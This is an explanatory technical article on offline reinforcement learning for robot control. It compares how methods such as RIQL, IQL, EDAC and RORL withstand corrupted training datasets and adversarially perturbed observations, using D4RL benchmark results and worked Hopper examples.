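# Corrupted training data and perturbed observations in offline reinforcement learning: does robustness to one carry over to the other?

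## What are the two threats, and where does each strike?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, perhaps from an earlier controller or a human operator, without interacting with the environment during training. This appeals to people working in robotics and health care, where letting a half-trained agent experiment is expensive or dangerous.

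Training-data corruption means that the records an offline reinforcement learning agent learns from contain logging errors or deliberate tampering. Observation perturbation happens after deployment, when noise or an attack alters the agent's sensor readings. Researchers have built defences against each and tend to call both kinds "robust". Whether a defence against one also helps against the other depends a good deal on the stage at which each threat acts.

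### Learning from a fixed dataset

The dataset consists of transitions (s, a, r, s′), where s is the state of the environment, a is the action the agent took, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the weighted sum of rewards over time, with the weight multiplied by a discount factor γ, usually 0.99, at each step. A Q-function Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

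Most methods learn the Q-function by moving Q(s, a) towards a "Bellman target", r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the policy would choose in s′. Because the target contains the Q-function, an error in the estimate for one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

The fixed dataset makes this worse. It records the consequences only of actions that somebody took, yet a neural network estimates a value for any action. Some of those estimates are too high, and a policy that seeks high values will favor the overrated actions. An online agent could discover the error by trying such an action, but an offline agent cannot. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty in its comparison of the two settings. Actions that the dataset does not cover are called "out-of-distribution",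 and the standard remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of whatever the data leave uncertain. One way to do so is to train several Q-functions side by side, as a Q-ensemble. Their estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so the learner can use the lowest estimate, or the average minus some multiple of their spread. Weighted imitation instead trains the policy to copy the dataset's actions, with more weight on the better ones.

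Nearly all the experiments on either threat use D4RL, a public collection of datasets for simulated control tasks. The three usual tasks, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, involve making a simulated figure run, walk or hop. Each task has several datasets, named after the skill of the policy that produced them. A "medium" dataset comes from one mediocre policy, while "medium-replay" holds everything such a policy experienced while it was learning. Results are reported as a normalised score, 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score), so a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Some scores fall slightly below 0 or above 100.

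### One transition, two ways of going wrong

Hopper is the simplest of the three figures. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a two-dimensional, one-legged body with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. The agent receives 11 numbers and sets three torques, each between −1 and 1. Under Farama's default settings, an episode lasts 1,000 steps but ends early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or leans more than 0.2 radians either way. The reward combines a term for forward speed, a constant bonus for staying upright and a small penalty for effort. In the open-source library MushroomRL, *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* sets their weights to 1, 1 and 0.001.

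In an invented transition, a hopper's torso leans 0.05 radians, the agent applies torques of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, and the hopper moves forward at speed 2. The reward is 1 + 2 − 0.001 × 0.98, or about 3.0. If the hopper earned this reward at every step indefinitely, its discounted return would be 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. The Bellman target is also 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300.

Now suppose that someone corrupts the record before training. What happens depends on the entry:

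- If the reward changes from 3 to −22, the target falls to −22 + 297 = 275.
- If the next state changes, the loss can be far larger. Let the recorded lean in s′ move from 0.05 to 0.15, close to the limit of 0.2. If the Q-function takes this for a figure about to fall, worth perhaps 40, the target drops to about 43.
- If the action changes, the learner credits a return of 300 to torques that nobody applied, and a learner that imitates will copy them.
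- If the state changes, the action is genuine but belongs to a different posture.

The trained policy then runs in a clean environment with accurate sensors. Accurate sensors cannot undo the harm, because it is in the network's weights.

Observation perturbation leaves the training data intact, so the Q-function is as good as the method can make it. The errors enter when the policy is running. The true lean is 0.05, but the policy receives 0.08, along with ten other slightly false numbers, and chooses torques based on them. The simulator applies those torques to the true posture and computes the reward and next state from the result. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its usual formal name, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary ν replaces the state s with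 ν(s), which must lie in a permitted set B(s) of neighbouring states. The policy acts on ν(s), while the environment continues from s. Their example is a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall.

This policy performs as well as before once the noise stops, but while the noise lasts, its mistakes add up. A few poorly chosen torques bring the hopper into a true posture that it would not otherwise have reached and that the dataset may not cover.

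### The corruption protocol

The usual test of robustness to corrupted training data comes from *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RIQL, a weighted-imitation method designed to tolerate such data. The test has two parameters, the corruption rate c, which is the share of transitions altered, and the corruption scale ε, which is the size of the alteration. The main experiments use c = 0.3 and ε = 1.

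In the random version, a chosen state s becomes s + λ · std(s), where std(s) is the standard deviation of each dimension across the dataset and λ is a random number drawn separately for each dimension, uniformly between −ε and ε. Actions and next states are corrupted the same way. Small random errors in reward have little effect on offline learners, so Yang, Zhong and colleagues instead replace the true reward with one drawn uniformly from −30ε to 30ε, a very large range for a hopper that earns about 3 per step.

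They also run a mixed attack, which draws a separate sample of transitions for each of the four entries. The share of corrupted transitions is therefore higher than the nominal rate. At a rate of 0.2, about 59% of transitions have at least one false entry (1 − 0.8⁴).

In the adversarial version, the attacker searches for harmful values instead of drawing them at random. The attacker first trains an agent on the clean data with EDAC, a pessimistic method built on a Q-ensemble, and keeps its Q-function, Q_p, and its policy, π_p. For each chosen transition, the attacker then searches the box of values within ε standard deviations of the true value in every dimension for the one that makes Q_p lowest. The search takes 100 gradient steps from a random start and clips the result back into the box after each step. It minimises Q_p(ŝ, a) for states, Q_p(s, â) for actions, and Q_p(ŝ′, π_p(ŝ′)) for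 next states, where the hat marks the false entry. The attacker corrupts rewards without a search, multiplying them by −ε, which only flips the sign when ε = 1.

These attacks make bad behaviour look good when they corrupt a state or action, because they attach a good outcome to a choice that Q_p rates poorly, and make good behaviour look bad when they corrupt a next state or reward. Adversarial corruption is not always more harmful than random corruption. EDAC scored 4.3 on Walker2d after random reward corruption and 57.3 after adversarial reward corruption, because flipping the sign of a reward of 3 creates a much smaller error than replacing it with a random value between −30 and 30.

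Yang, Zhong and colleagues run each trained agent in the clean environment for 10 episodes and average the results over four random seeds. Later work has kept this general design. Xu and Chen (2025) also test on D4RL with random and adversarial corruption in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They report that even algorithms designed to be robust fail under observation corruption and mixed corruption.

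A score under "state corruption" does not measure quite the same thing in the RIQL paper as in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), because the two store data differently. The RIQL protocol stores separate transitions, so one record can contain a corrupted next state while the following record holds the true copy of that state. *Tackling Data Corruption* stores whole trajectories, in which the next state of one step is also the state of the following step. Corrupting one therefore corrupts the other, which leaves only states, actions and rewards as separate targets.

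### The perturbation protocol

For deployment, the reference is *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), which smooths the policy and the Q-functions around the recorded states. *RORL* trains on clean data, then at test time lets the observation move anywhere within an "l-infinity ball" of radius ε around its true value, which means that all dimensions may shift at once, but none by more than ε. It rescales each dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 beforehand, so ε is again in standard deviations, and ranges from 0 to 0.3.

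The attacker at deployment chooses the false observation ŝ in one of three ways. The random attack draws ŝ uniformly from the ball. The action-difference attack picks the ŝ that maximises the divergence between the policy's action distributions π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ). The minimum-Q attack picks the ŝ that leads the policy to the worst action for the true state, by minimising Q(s, π(ŝ)). Adversarial state corruption of the dataset also minimises a Q-value, but it uses Q_p(ŝ, a), the value of the dataset's original action in the false state.

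A policy's score depends heavily on how thoroughly the attacker searches for a perturbation. The basic attack tries 50 random points in the ball and keeps the best. The stronger "mixed-order" version starts from 20 points and takes 10 gradient steps from each. For EDAC on Walker2d, the score averaged over all scales was 95.1 under random noise, 68.3 under the basic action-difference attack and 37.2 under its mixed-order version. A claim of robustness to perturbed observations therefore means little unless we know which attack the policy faced.

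Both targeted attacks use the victim's own policy, and minimum Q also uses its Q-function, which is a strong assumption about what the attacker knows. A jagged Q-function can also mislead the attacker and make the agent look safer than it is. When Yang, Bai and colleagues compared RORL and EDAC under attackers that used the same Q-function, RORL's lead on Walker2d at the largest minimum-Q attack grew from 37.3 points to 51.2. Xu, Yang and colleagues assume the attacker knows less. Their action-difference attack finds the observation that most changes the action of a separate, previously trained policy, then shows it to the agent under test. They also test larger perturbations, up to a scale of 0.5.

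### How the threats compare

| | Training-data corruption | Observation perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Recorded states, actions, rewards or next states | The observation that reaches the policy |
| What stays true | The environment and all observations at deployment | The dataset, the real state and the real rewards |
| When | Once, before training | At every step, after training |
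| Usual size | 30% of transitions, by up to 1 standard deviation per dimension; random rewards from −30 to 30 | Every observation, by up to 0.3 standard deviations per dimension |
| What a targeted attacker knows | The clean data, and a Q-function and policy trained on them | The victim's policy and, for minimum Q, its Q-function |
| Measure of success | Normalised score in a clean environment | Normalised score under attack, at each scale or averaged over scales |

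The difference in size is easy to miss because papers on both threats use ε. A corrupted state may be more than three times as far from the true value, in each dimension, as any observation in the RORL tests. But corruption affects only 30% of the records, while perturbation affects every observation. For random noise on states, the average error is the same. Uniform noise of up to 1 standard deviation has a mean size of 0.5, which averages 0.15 per reading when it affects 30% of the records, and noise of up to 0.3 on every observation also averages 0.15. Corruption concentrates the error in fewer records, so the squared error, which many learning methods minimise, averages about 0.10 per reading for corruption and 0.03 for perturbation.

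When a dataset is corrupted, the learner could in principle use the clean majority of records to identify the bad ones or give them less weight. A policy acting on perturbed observations has no clean observation to use instead, but its defense can rely on the true observation being close to the one it receives.

EDAC did much better with perturbed observations than with corrupted training data. Trained on clean Walker2d data, it averaged 95.1 under random perturbation, as above. In the experiments of Yang, Zhong and colleagues, it trained on Walker2d data with 30% of the states randomly corrupted and scored −0.2 when tested with unperturbed observations, no better than acting at random. The comparison is rough because the numbers come from separate studies and different datasets (medium and medium-replay). But the choice of dataset is unlikely to explain the gap, since EDAC scored 87.6 on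 medium and 94.0 on medium-replay with clean data and clean tests in the RORL experiments.

### Why both are called "robust"

The word "robust" came to reinforcement learning from several areas of research. In control theory, it described controllers designed for the worst case, and Yang, Bai and colleagues trace robust reinforcement learning to that work, particularly H-infinity control. Robust Markov decision processes applied the idea to environments whose transition probabilities are uncertain. The attacks on observations then came from research on adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a neural network. As Zhang and colleagues point out, observations, actions, dynamics and rewards can each be uncertain, and there is "robust" work on all four.

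Statisticians had meanwhile been using "robust" to describe an estimator that a few extreme data points cannot move far from the right answer. Work on corrupted datasets builds on this second meaning, and RIQL borrows one of its classic tools, Peter Huber's loss function, which limits the influence of outliers. Although Rui Yang is the first author of both the RORL and RIQL papers, the "robust" in their names has different origins.

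The RIQL paper distinguishes the two threats, noting that earlier robust offline methods mostly learn from clean data and defend against attacks at evaluation. Ayabe and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness "training-time" and "testing-time". Their testing-time category is broader than observation perturbation because it also includes failing actuators and changed friction, which alter how the robot moves without perturbing its observations.

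## How does smoothing protect a policy from perturbed observations?

Smoothing trains a policy to choose similar actions in nearby states, so a slightly false observation is less likely to change its action much. In the earlier example, the hopper leans 0.05 radians, but the policy observes 0.08. If this error raises the first torque from 0.5 to 0.55, the stride hardly changes, but if it raises the torque to 0.9, the hopper may fall. To make the smaller change more likely, the learner searches near each state in the training data for the state where the policy's action differs most, and adds a penalty for the difference.

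Researchers first developed smoothing for online agents. With a fixed dataset, smoothing alone helped much less. RORL, the best-known offline smoothing method, also depends heavily on pessimism about the states around the data.

### Smoothing in online reinforcement learning

In the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang and colleagues, an adversary changes what the policy observes but not the true state. For a fixed policy, repeated Bellman updates that include a minimum over the permitted false observations give the policy's value under the worst adversary. Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic policy that is best in every state, but Zhang and colleagues proved that under the worst adversary there may be no policy, deterministic or random, that is best in every state. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal with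 true observations earns nothing once the adversary mixes up the states. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward because its action probabilities don't depend on what it observes.

That random policy is perfectly smooth but performs poorly, so smoothness can be only one term in the objective. Zhang and colleagues chose their smoothness term because the return lost to the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action distribution. If the policy draws actions from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, the penalty is half the squared shift in the mean action, divided by the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a shift in mean torque from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a penalty of ½ × (0.4 / 0.2)² = 2, and a shift from 0.5 to 0.55 gives about 0.03.

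The learner must find the worst neighbouring state before it can compute the penalty. An ordinary gradient search cannot move from the true state, because the difference in actions is at its minimum there, so the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues either added noise to the search or used a convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound on the difference in actions over the whole permitted set.

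In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Hopper, the smoothing penalty worked better than the simpler approach of attacking the agent's observations during training and letting it adapt. They used PPO, a standard online method, with a perturbation scale of 0.075. Plain PPO earned a return of 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. PPO trained with attacks on half of its steps earned 174 even without an attack at test time. With the smoothing penalty instead, PPO earned 3,523 without an attack and 1,403 under the strongest one. The attacked return was nearly twice that of plain PPO, but still 60% below what the smoothed agent earned with true observations. The gain was much larger on Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 state dimensions, where smoothing raised the return under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074.

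In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed almost the same penalty in their method, SR²L, but mainly to learn from less data. They argued that physical systems usually move smoothly from state to state, so a good policy should usually be smooth too, and a learner that favours smooth policies has fewer candidates to search through. Smoothing also has a root in robust statistics, since they took the idea from a measure in that field called "local shift sensitivity".

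SR²L measures the change in a stochastic policy with Jeffrey's divergence, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) over both directions. A second version instead smooths the Q-function by penalising (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))² at the worst neighbour ŝ. A policy that learns from a smooth Q-function should become smoother too. Shen and colleagues tested SR²L on Swimmer and HalfCheetah with random and adversarial errors in the observations, and found that smoothing slowed the decline in returns.

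### Why a fixed dataset makes smoothing harder

An offline agent cannot visit a state to check its estimate, and the neighbours of a recorded state may lie outside the data.

Smoothing can then spread overestimates. For example, a dataset might include a hopper that leaned 0.19 radians and recovered, giving that state an estimated value of 200. A lean of 0.21 would end the episode, but Q-smoothing pulls the two states' values together because the states are close. If the data contain nothing beyond 0.2, there is no record to correct the overestimate at 0.21. The policy's action in an unfamiliar state may well be out-of-distribution too, which adds to the problem.

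The pessimism already built into offline methods did not make them smooth. In the RORL paper, Yang and colleagues showed this with CQL, a popular method that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the dataset. They trained CQL on the Walker2d medium dataset, then took recorded state-action pairs and moved each state, within a radius of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.14, to where the policy's action distribution changed most. The larger the radius, the further the Q-values of the recorded actions moved from their original curve. Even very small perturbations also lowered CQL's return. When they added their smoothing loss to CQL's training, the Q-values shifted less and the policy withstood attacks better, especially large ones.

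CQL's pessimism applies to actions, so its Q-function can still change abruptly from one state to the next. An offline learner that smooths across states therefore also needs some pessimism about states, or it risks the overestimates described above.

### RORL, one loss at a time

RORL starts from SAC-10, an offline version of the soft actor-critic algorithm with ten Q-functions. For each record, it uses a separate loss for each of three pairs: the recorded state and action (s, a), a neighbouring state with the recorded action (ŝ, a), and a neighbouring state with an action the current policy would choose there (ŝ, â).

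**The recorded pair** gets an ordinary Bellman loss with a cautious target:

r + γ [minⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

The minimum is over slowly updated copies of the ten Q-functions, and the last term rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Ignoring that term, suppose the reward is 3 and the ten estimates for the next state range from 285 to 300. The target is 3 + 0.99 × 285, or about 285, whereas using the highest estimate would give 300.

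**The neighbouring state with the recorded action** gets the smoothing loss. Write δ for the gap Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a). SR²L penalises δ² whichever way the gap goes. Yang and colleagues penalise an overestimate more heavily than an underestimate, since a neighbour that looks too good can lure the policy out of the data:

(1 − τ) δ² if δ is positive, and τ δ² if δ is negative

With τ = 0.2, the setting used throughout, a gap of +2 gives a loss of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and a gap of −2 gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Training uses the neighbour with the highest loss, so the search also favours neighbours whose values are overestimated. On clean Walker2d data, the symmetric setting of τ = 0.5 did worse than leaving out Q-smoothing. So did τ = 1, which penalises only underestimates, and τ = 0 also did poorly.

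**The neighbouring state with the policy's own action** gets the out-of-distribution penalty, which supplies the pessimism about states. RORL measures uncertainty as the standard deviation u of the ensemble's estimates, and gives each Q-function the target

Qᵢ(ŝ, â) − λu

The penalty is large only where the ensemble members' estimates differ widely. If three members have estimates of 8, 10 and 12, and λ is 1, the mean is 10 and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67, so u is 1.63 and the middle member's target falls to 8.37. If the estimates were 9.9, 10 and 10.1, u would be 0.08 and that target would fall only to 9.92.

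Each update lowers the value further below its current level, so too much lowering could make the whole Q-function negative. Yang and colleagues guard against this on many datasets by shrinking λ during training, for example from 2 to 0.1 on Hopper medium.

The Q-function is trained to minimise the sum of the three losses, with a weight of 0.0001 on smoothing and up to 0.5 on the out-of-distribution penalty. The smoothing weight is so small that the loss matters only for large gaps. An overestimate of 2 adds 0.0003 to the total, and one of about 112 adds 1. In Hopper, where good states have values of about 300, gaps that large could occur, but only if the Q-function changes very sharply between nearby states.

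The policy's loss favours actions for which the lowest of the ten Q-values is high, includes the same reward for randomness, and penalizes the largest Jeffrey's divergence between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ). The penalty's weight is between 0.1 and 1 in the main experiments. To find the worst neighbour for either smoothing loss, RORL draws 10 or 20 random points and keeps the worst. A gradient search took about two and a half times as long and gave very similar results.

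Yang and colleagues also analyse a simplified RORL in a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transitions are linear in a known feature vector φ(s, a). The uncertainty about a state-action pair is then proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Λ grows as the data cover more directions of the feature space. Smoothing adds the differences between neighbouring states' features to Λ. If the features are just the state, m records with neighbours up to ε away add about mε²/3 in every direction. This reduces both the uncertainty and the bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The proof assumes that true values hardly differ between neighbouring states and that the learner has correct targets for out-of-distribution pairs, which a real learner does not have. The result concerns performance with accurate observations, so it cannot explain robustness to perturbed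 ones.

### How well did RORL do?

RORL's high clean scores and its robustness scores come from different agents. Yang and colleagues trained the agents for the clean benchmark with neighbourhoods of at most 0.01 standard deviations, and those for the attack experiments with larger ones, up to 0.07.

The clean benchmark covers 15 datasets, five each for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with four random seeds per dataset. RORL's normalised score averaged 85.7, while EDAC averaged 71.2 when Yang and colleagues ran it with ten Q-functions, the same number as RORL.

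About two thirds of the 14.5-point gap comes from three datasets on which EDAC with ten Q-functions was unstable (Hopper medium-expert, Hopper expert and Walker2d expert). On Walker2d expert, it averaged 57.8 with a standard deviation of 55.7 across seeds, which suggests that some runs learned the task and others failed. The published version of EDAC, with 10 to 50 Q-functions, averaged 82.9 across all datasets. RORL's main advantage in clean conditions seems to be that it needs a smaller ensemble.

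Yang and colleagues used only the three medium datasets for the attacks. They perturbed observations at scales from 0 to 0.3, so the largest test perturbation was more than four times the largest in training. The scores below are averages over all scales.

| Task | Method | Random noise | Mixed-order minimum-Q attack | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | RORL | 58.6 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
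| HalfCheetah | EDAC | 59.2 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-10 | 60.1 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| Walker2d | RORL | 94.1 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Walker2d | EDAC | 95.1 | 35.9 | 59.7 |
| Walker2d | SAC-10 | 48.2 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| Hopper | RORL | 84.8 | 34.7 | 60.7 |
| Hopper | EDAC | 72.2 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
| Hopper | SAC-10 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

RORL had the best average on every task, by more than 10 points on Walker2d and Hopper, but it had no advantage against random noise on HalfCheetah or Walker2d. Its lead on those two tasks came from the targeted attacks, though the strongest attack still cut its Walker2d average to less than half its score under random noise. SAC-10's Hopper result has little to do with perturbations, since that agent scored 0.8 on clean Hopper medium data too.

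These experiments all used clean training data. RORL's smoothing and penalty both assume that a recorded state is correct and build a neighbourhood around it, so the results don't show what happens when the recorded state is wrong. Xu and colleagues later corrupted the training data and then perturbed the observations.

### Which part of RORL gives the protection?

Yang and colleagues removed RORL's components one at a time, but only on Walker2d medium. The scores are again averages over perturbation scales from 0 to 0.3.

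| Version | Random noise | Action-difference attack | Minimum-Q attack | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 90.9 | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| No Q-smoothing | 92.7 | 91.1 | 62.2 | 68.7 |
| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 78.7 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Penalty at recorded states only | 74.1 | 70.5 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| No out-of-distribution penalty | 68.4 | 62.0 | 35.9 | 45.2 |

The out-of-distribution penalty mattered most and Q-smoothing least. In the fourth row, the learner still lowers the value of uncertain actions, but only in states that the dataset contains. This recovered 7 of the 26 points that the full penalty added, so most of the benefit came from pessimism about the neighbouring states.

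Some of those 26 points reflect a difference in skill rather than robustness. Without the penalty, the agent also did much worse on clean Walker2d, falling close to SAC-10, and a policy that walks badly will score badly under any attack. A rough correction is to divide each score by the same agent's score under random noise. Under the action-difference attack, full RORL keeps 97% of its score, compared with 91% without the penalty and 85% without policy smoothing. Under the minimum-Q attack, the figures are 75%, 52% and 72%, respectively. So the penalty protects against perturbations, particularly those aimed at low Q-values, but policy smoothing matters more against an attacker who tries to change the action.

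Each smoothing loss helped most against the attack it resembles. Policy smoothing added 12 points under the action-difference attack, and Q-smoothing added 9 under the minimum-Q attack. Neither added as much as 2 points under random noise.

The HalfCheetah results show the effect of smoothing alone more clearly, because Yang and colleagues switched off the out-of-distribution penalty for that task after finding that ten Q-functions were already pessimistic enough. RORL on HalfCheetah is therefore SAC-10 plus the two smoothing losses, which raised the average score under attack slightly, from 41.1 to 43.6.

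Smoothing did not help other offline methods much either. When Yang and colleagues added both smoothing losses to EDAC on Walker2d, robustness improved slightly at scales of 0.2 to 0.3, but overall performance under attack got significantly worse. They also tried smoothing with IQL, a weighted-imitation method with no large ensemble, and it helped slightly on Walker2d and Hopper and almost not at all on HalfCheetah. They concluded that smoothing in the offline setting needs to be combined with explicit pessimism about unfamiliar states.

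The IQL test only weakly supports this, because it reused RORL's smoothing settings, including the tiny weight on Q-smoothing. Yang and colleagues retuned those settings for a separate set of maze tasks with accurate observations. Smoothing then raised IQL's score on four of six datasets, though the average rose only from 63.0 to 64.0.

The extra losses also slow training. On one V100 graphics processor, RORL took about 30 seconds per 1,000 training steps on Hopper, compared with 18 for EDAC and 13 for SAC-10. Over the full 3 million steps, that is roughly 25 hours for RORL and 11 for SAC-10. Yang and colleagues suggest dropping Q-smoothing when computing power is limited, since it takes the most time and contributes the least.

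### Smoothing since RORL

*Towards Robust Policy* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the view that smoothing needs RORL's kind of penalty. It adds smoothing losses for the policy or the Q-function to three established offline methods, BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC, without RORL's ensemble. The Q-function loss is symmetric, as in SR²L. The paper reports consistent improvements on D4RL, both under attack and with clean observations.

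The two findings may be compatible. BCQ and TD3+BC keep the policy close to the dataset's actions, and CQL lowers the values of unseen actions, so all three already limit how far a policy can exploit an overestimated value. But IQL also stays close to the data and gained little, so this limit cannot be the whole explanation. Differences in tuning could explain some of the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues also strengthened the attack by having the attacker first observe the policy in the test environment and train a separate Q-function on its behavior. A jagged or inaccurate Q-function inside the agent therefore no longer makes the policy look more robust than it is. This was the most damaging of their four attacks.

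*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies smoothing to plain imitation of recorded actions. It limits the policy's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it, over the whole input space. It can therefore certify how much performance the policy could lose under the worst permitted observation error, which RORL cannot do. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026), on reinforcement learning in general, explains that smoothing over the whole state space makes the policy less expressive, so it may be unable to react sharply where the task requires it. The alternative is to smooth locally, for instance over the distance that the system covers in one step. RORL is already local in this sense, because it smooths only around recorded states.

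Research on online reinforcement learning has meanwhile moved towards adversaries that learn. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the adversary is a reinforcement learning agent that trains against the policy. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) continues this line of research, but does not compare its method experimentally with offline methods because their assumptions differ from its own. Other work uses RORL as a component. In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), a denoiser cleans each observation before a policy such as RORL's receives it.

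The broadest recent comparison is *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of 23 algorithms, 17 of them designed to be robust. Four years after its publication, RORL is the strongest offline robust method in the library. This result is limited evidence about perturbed observations, because all 110 offline test conditions in the main comparison change the robot, its surroundings or its actions. Perturbed observations appear only in smaller sets of tests. One, on Hopper, applies one disturbance at a time, including three kinds of random observation noise and two attacks at scales of 0.02 and 0.05. Another, on a simulated robot arm called Pusher, includes sensor noise among several disturbances that act together.

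In the single-disturbance tests on Hopper, which also covered actions, dynamics and delays, the best offline method varied with the type of disturbance. Chen and colleagues found that methods did not reliably do best against the disturbance they were designed for. Most offline robust methods scored close to the standard algorithms they were built on, while online robust methods often improved on theirs by a lot. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods may have gained less because a fixed dataset may cover few of the disturbances in the tests, and because the conservative updates offline learning needs may limit the gains.

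## What lets a learner withstand corrupted training data?

The learners that best withstand corrupted training data get their policies mainly by imitating recorded actions, and they limit how much any single record can affect what they learn. Pessimistic methods are among those that corrupted training data harms most, even though pessimism did the most to protect RORL from perturbed observations.

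### Why imitation holds up

The main evidence is the benchmark in the RIQL paper. Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained seven methods on the medium-replay datasets, at their usual corruption rate of 0.3 and scale of 1. The table shows five of them under random corruption, with scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. The last column gives each method's average drop relative to its score with clean data.

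| Method | False states | False actions | False rewards | False next states | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.4% |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 17.0% |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 31.2% |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 61.5% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 68.5% |

Behaviour cloning copies every recorded action with equal weight. Random corruption barely lowered its score, but the score was already low because the method does not try to tell good actions from bad ones. Half of the tests could not affect it, because they corrupted rewards or next states, which it never uses. Random errors in the actions did little harm, probably because they are too high as often as too low and so tend to cancel out over many similar records. Adversarial errors do not cancel out, and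 behaviour cloning's average score fell from 23.8 to 11.6 when Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted the actions adversarially.

IQL (implicit Q-learning) also imitates, but it gives better actions more weight. It learns a value V(s) for each state, weighted towards the better actions recorded there, and trains Q(s, a) on the target r + γV(s′), so it never has to estimate the value of an action missing from the data. The policy then copies each recorded action with weight exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), where β is 3 in these experiments. An action whose Q(s, a) is 0.5 above V(s) gets a weight of about 4.5, and one 0.5 below gets about 0.22.

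To find out which part of IQL makes it robust, Yang, Zhong and colleagues changed one part at a time, using Hopper and Walker2d data with all four entries corrupted, each at a rate of 0.1. Removing the lean towards better actions in V lowered the score, but replacing the weighted imitation lowered it almost to zero, well below behaviour cloning's. The altered policy instead followed the Q-function's gradient, shifting its action in each state in whichever direction raised the estimated value.

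A policy trained by gradient ascent on the Q-function moves toward the actions with the highest estimated values, and corrupted data can make the wrong actions score highest. Weighted imitation is much less vulnerable to false values. In IQL, the policy's action in a state is roughly a weighted average of the actions recorded in similar states, so a false Q-value can change the weights but cannot move the average outside the range of those actions.

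The ablation exaggerates the effect of corruption, though. Nothing kept the altered IQL away from out-of-distribution actions, so it might have failed on clean data too, and Yang, Zhong and colleagues ran the comparison only on corrupted data. EDAC is better evidence because it also follows the gradient of its value estimates, but its pessimism discourages out-of-distribution actions and it scores well on clean data. Its average score was still only about 1 when either the states or the next states were corrupted.

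EDAC's results also show that gradient ascent can work with some corrupted data. When actions were randomly corrupted, EDAC averaged 77.1, more than RIQL. The rewards and next states in those records are still correct, so the Bellman targets may remain good enough to learn from. Under adversarial action corruption, however, EDAC averaged only 33.4, while RIQL averaged 53.8.

### What RIQL repairs

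IQL's weakness is dynamics corruption, under which it scored lower than behaviour cloning. RIQL keeps IQL's weighted imitation and adds observation normalisation, the Huber loss and a quantile over an ensemble of Q-functions.

Observation normalisation, the same kind of rescaling that RORL uses, keeps dimensions with large values from dominating. Earlier researchers found that normalisation made little difference to offline learning from clean data, but in Yang, Zhong and colleagues' ablations, it helped against all four kinds of corruption.

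The Huber loss deals with the extreme Bellman targets that dynamics corruption produces, such as the target of 43 instead of 300 in the hopper example. A squared loss gives such a target enormous influence, because an error of 257 costs over 66,000 times as much as an error of 1. RIQL instead uses

x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise,

where x is the difference between the target and the estimate, and δ is a threshold. Beyond δ, the loss grows only in proportion to the error.

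Suppose the dataset contains ten records of nearly the same state and action, and three have a false next state. The seven correct records have a target of 300, and the three false ones have a target of 43. The squared loss is minimized at the mean of the ten targets, about 223. The Huber loss with δ = 1 is minimized at about 299.6, because each false target contributes no more to the gradient than a true target that is off by 1.

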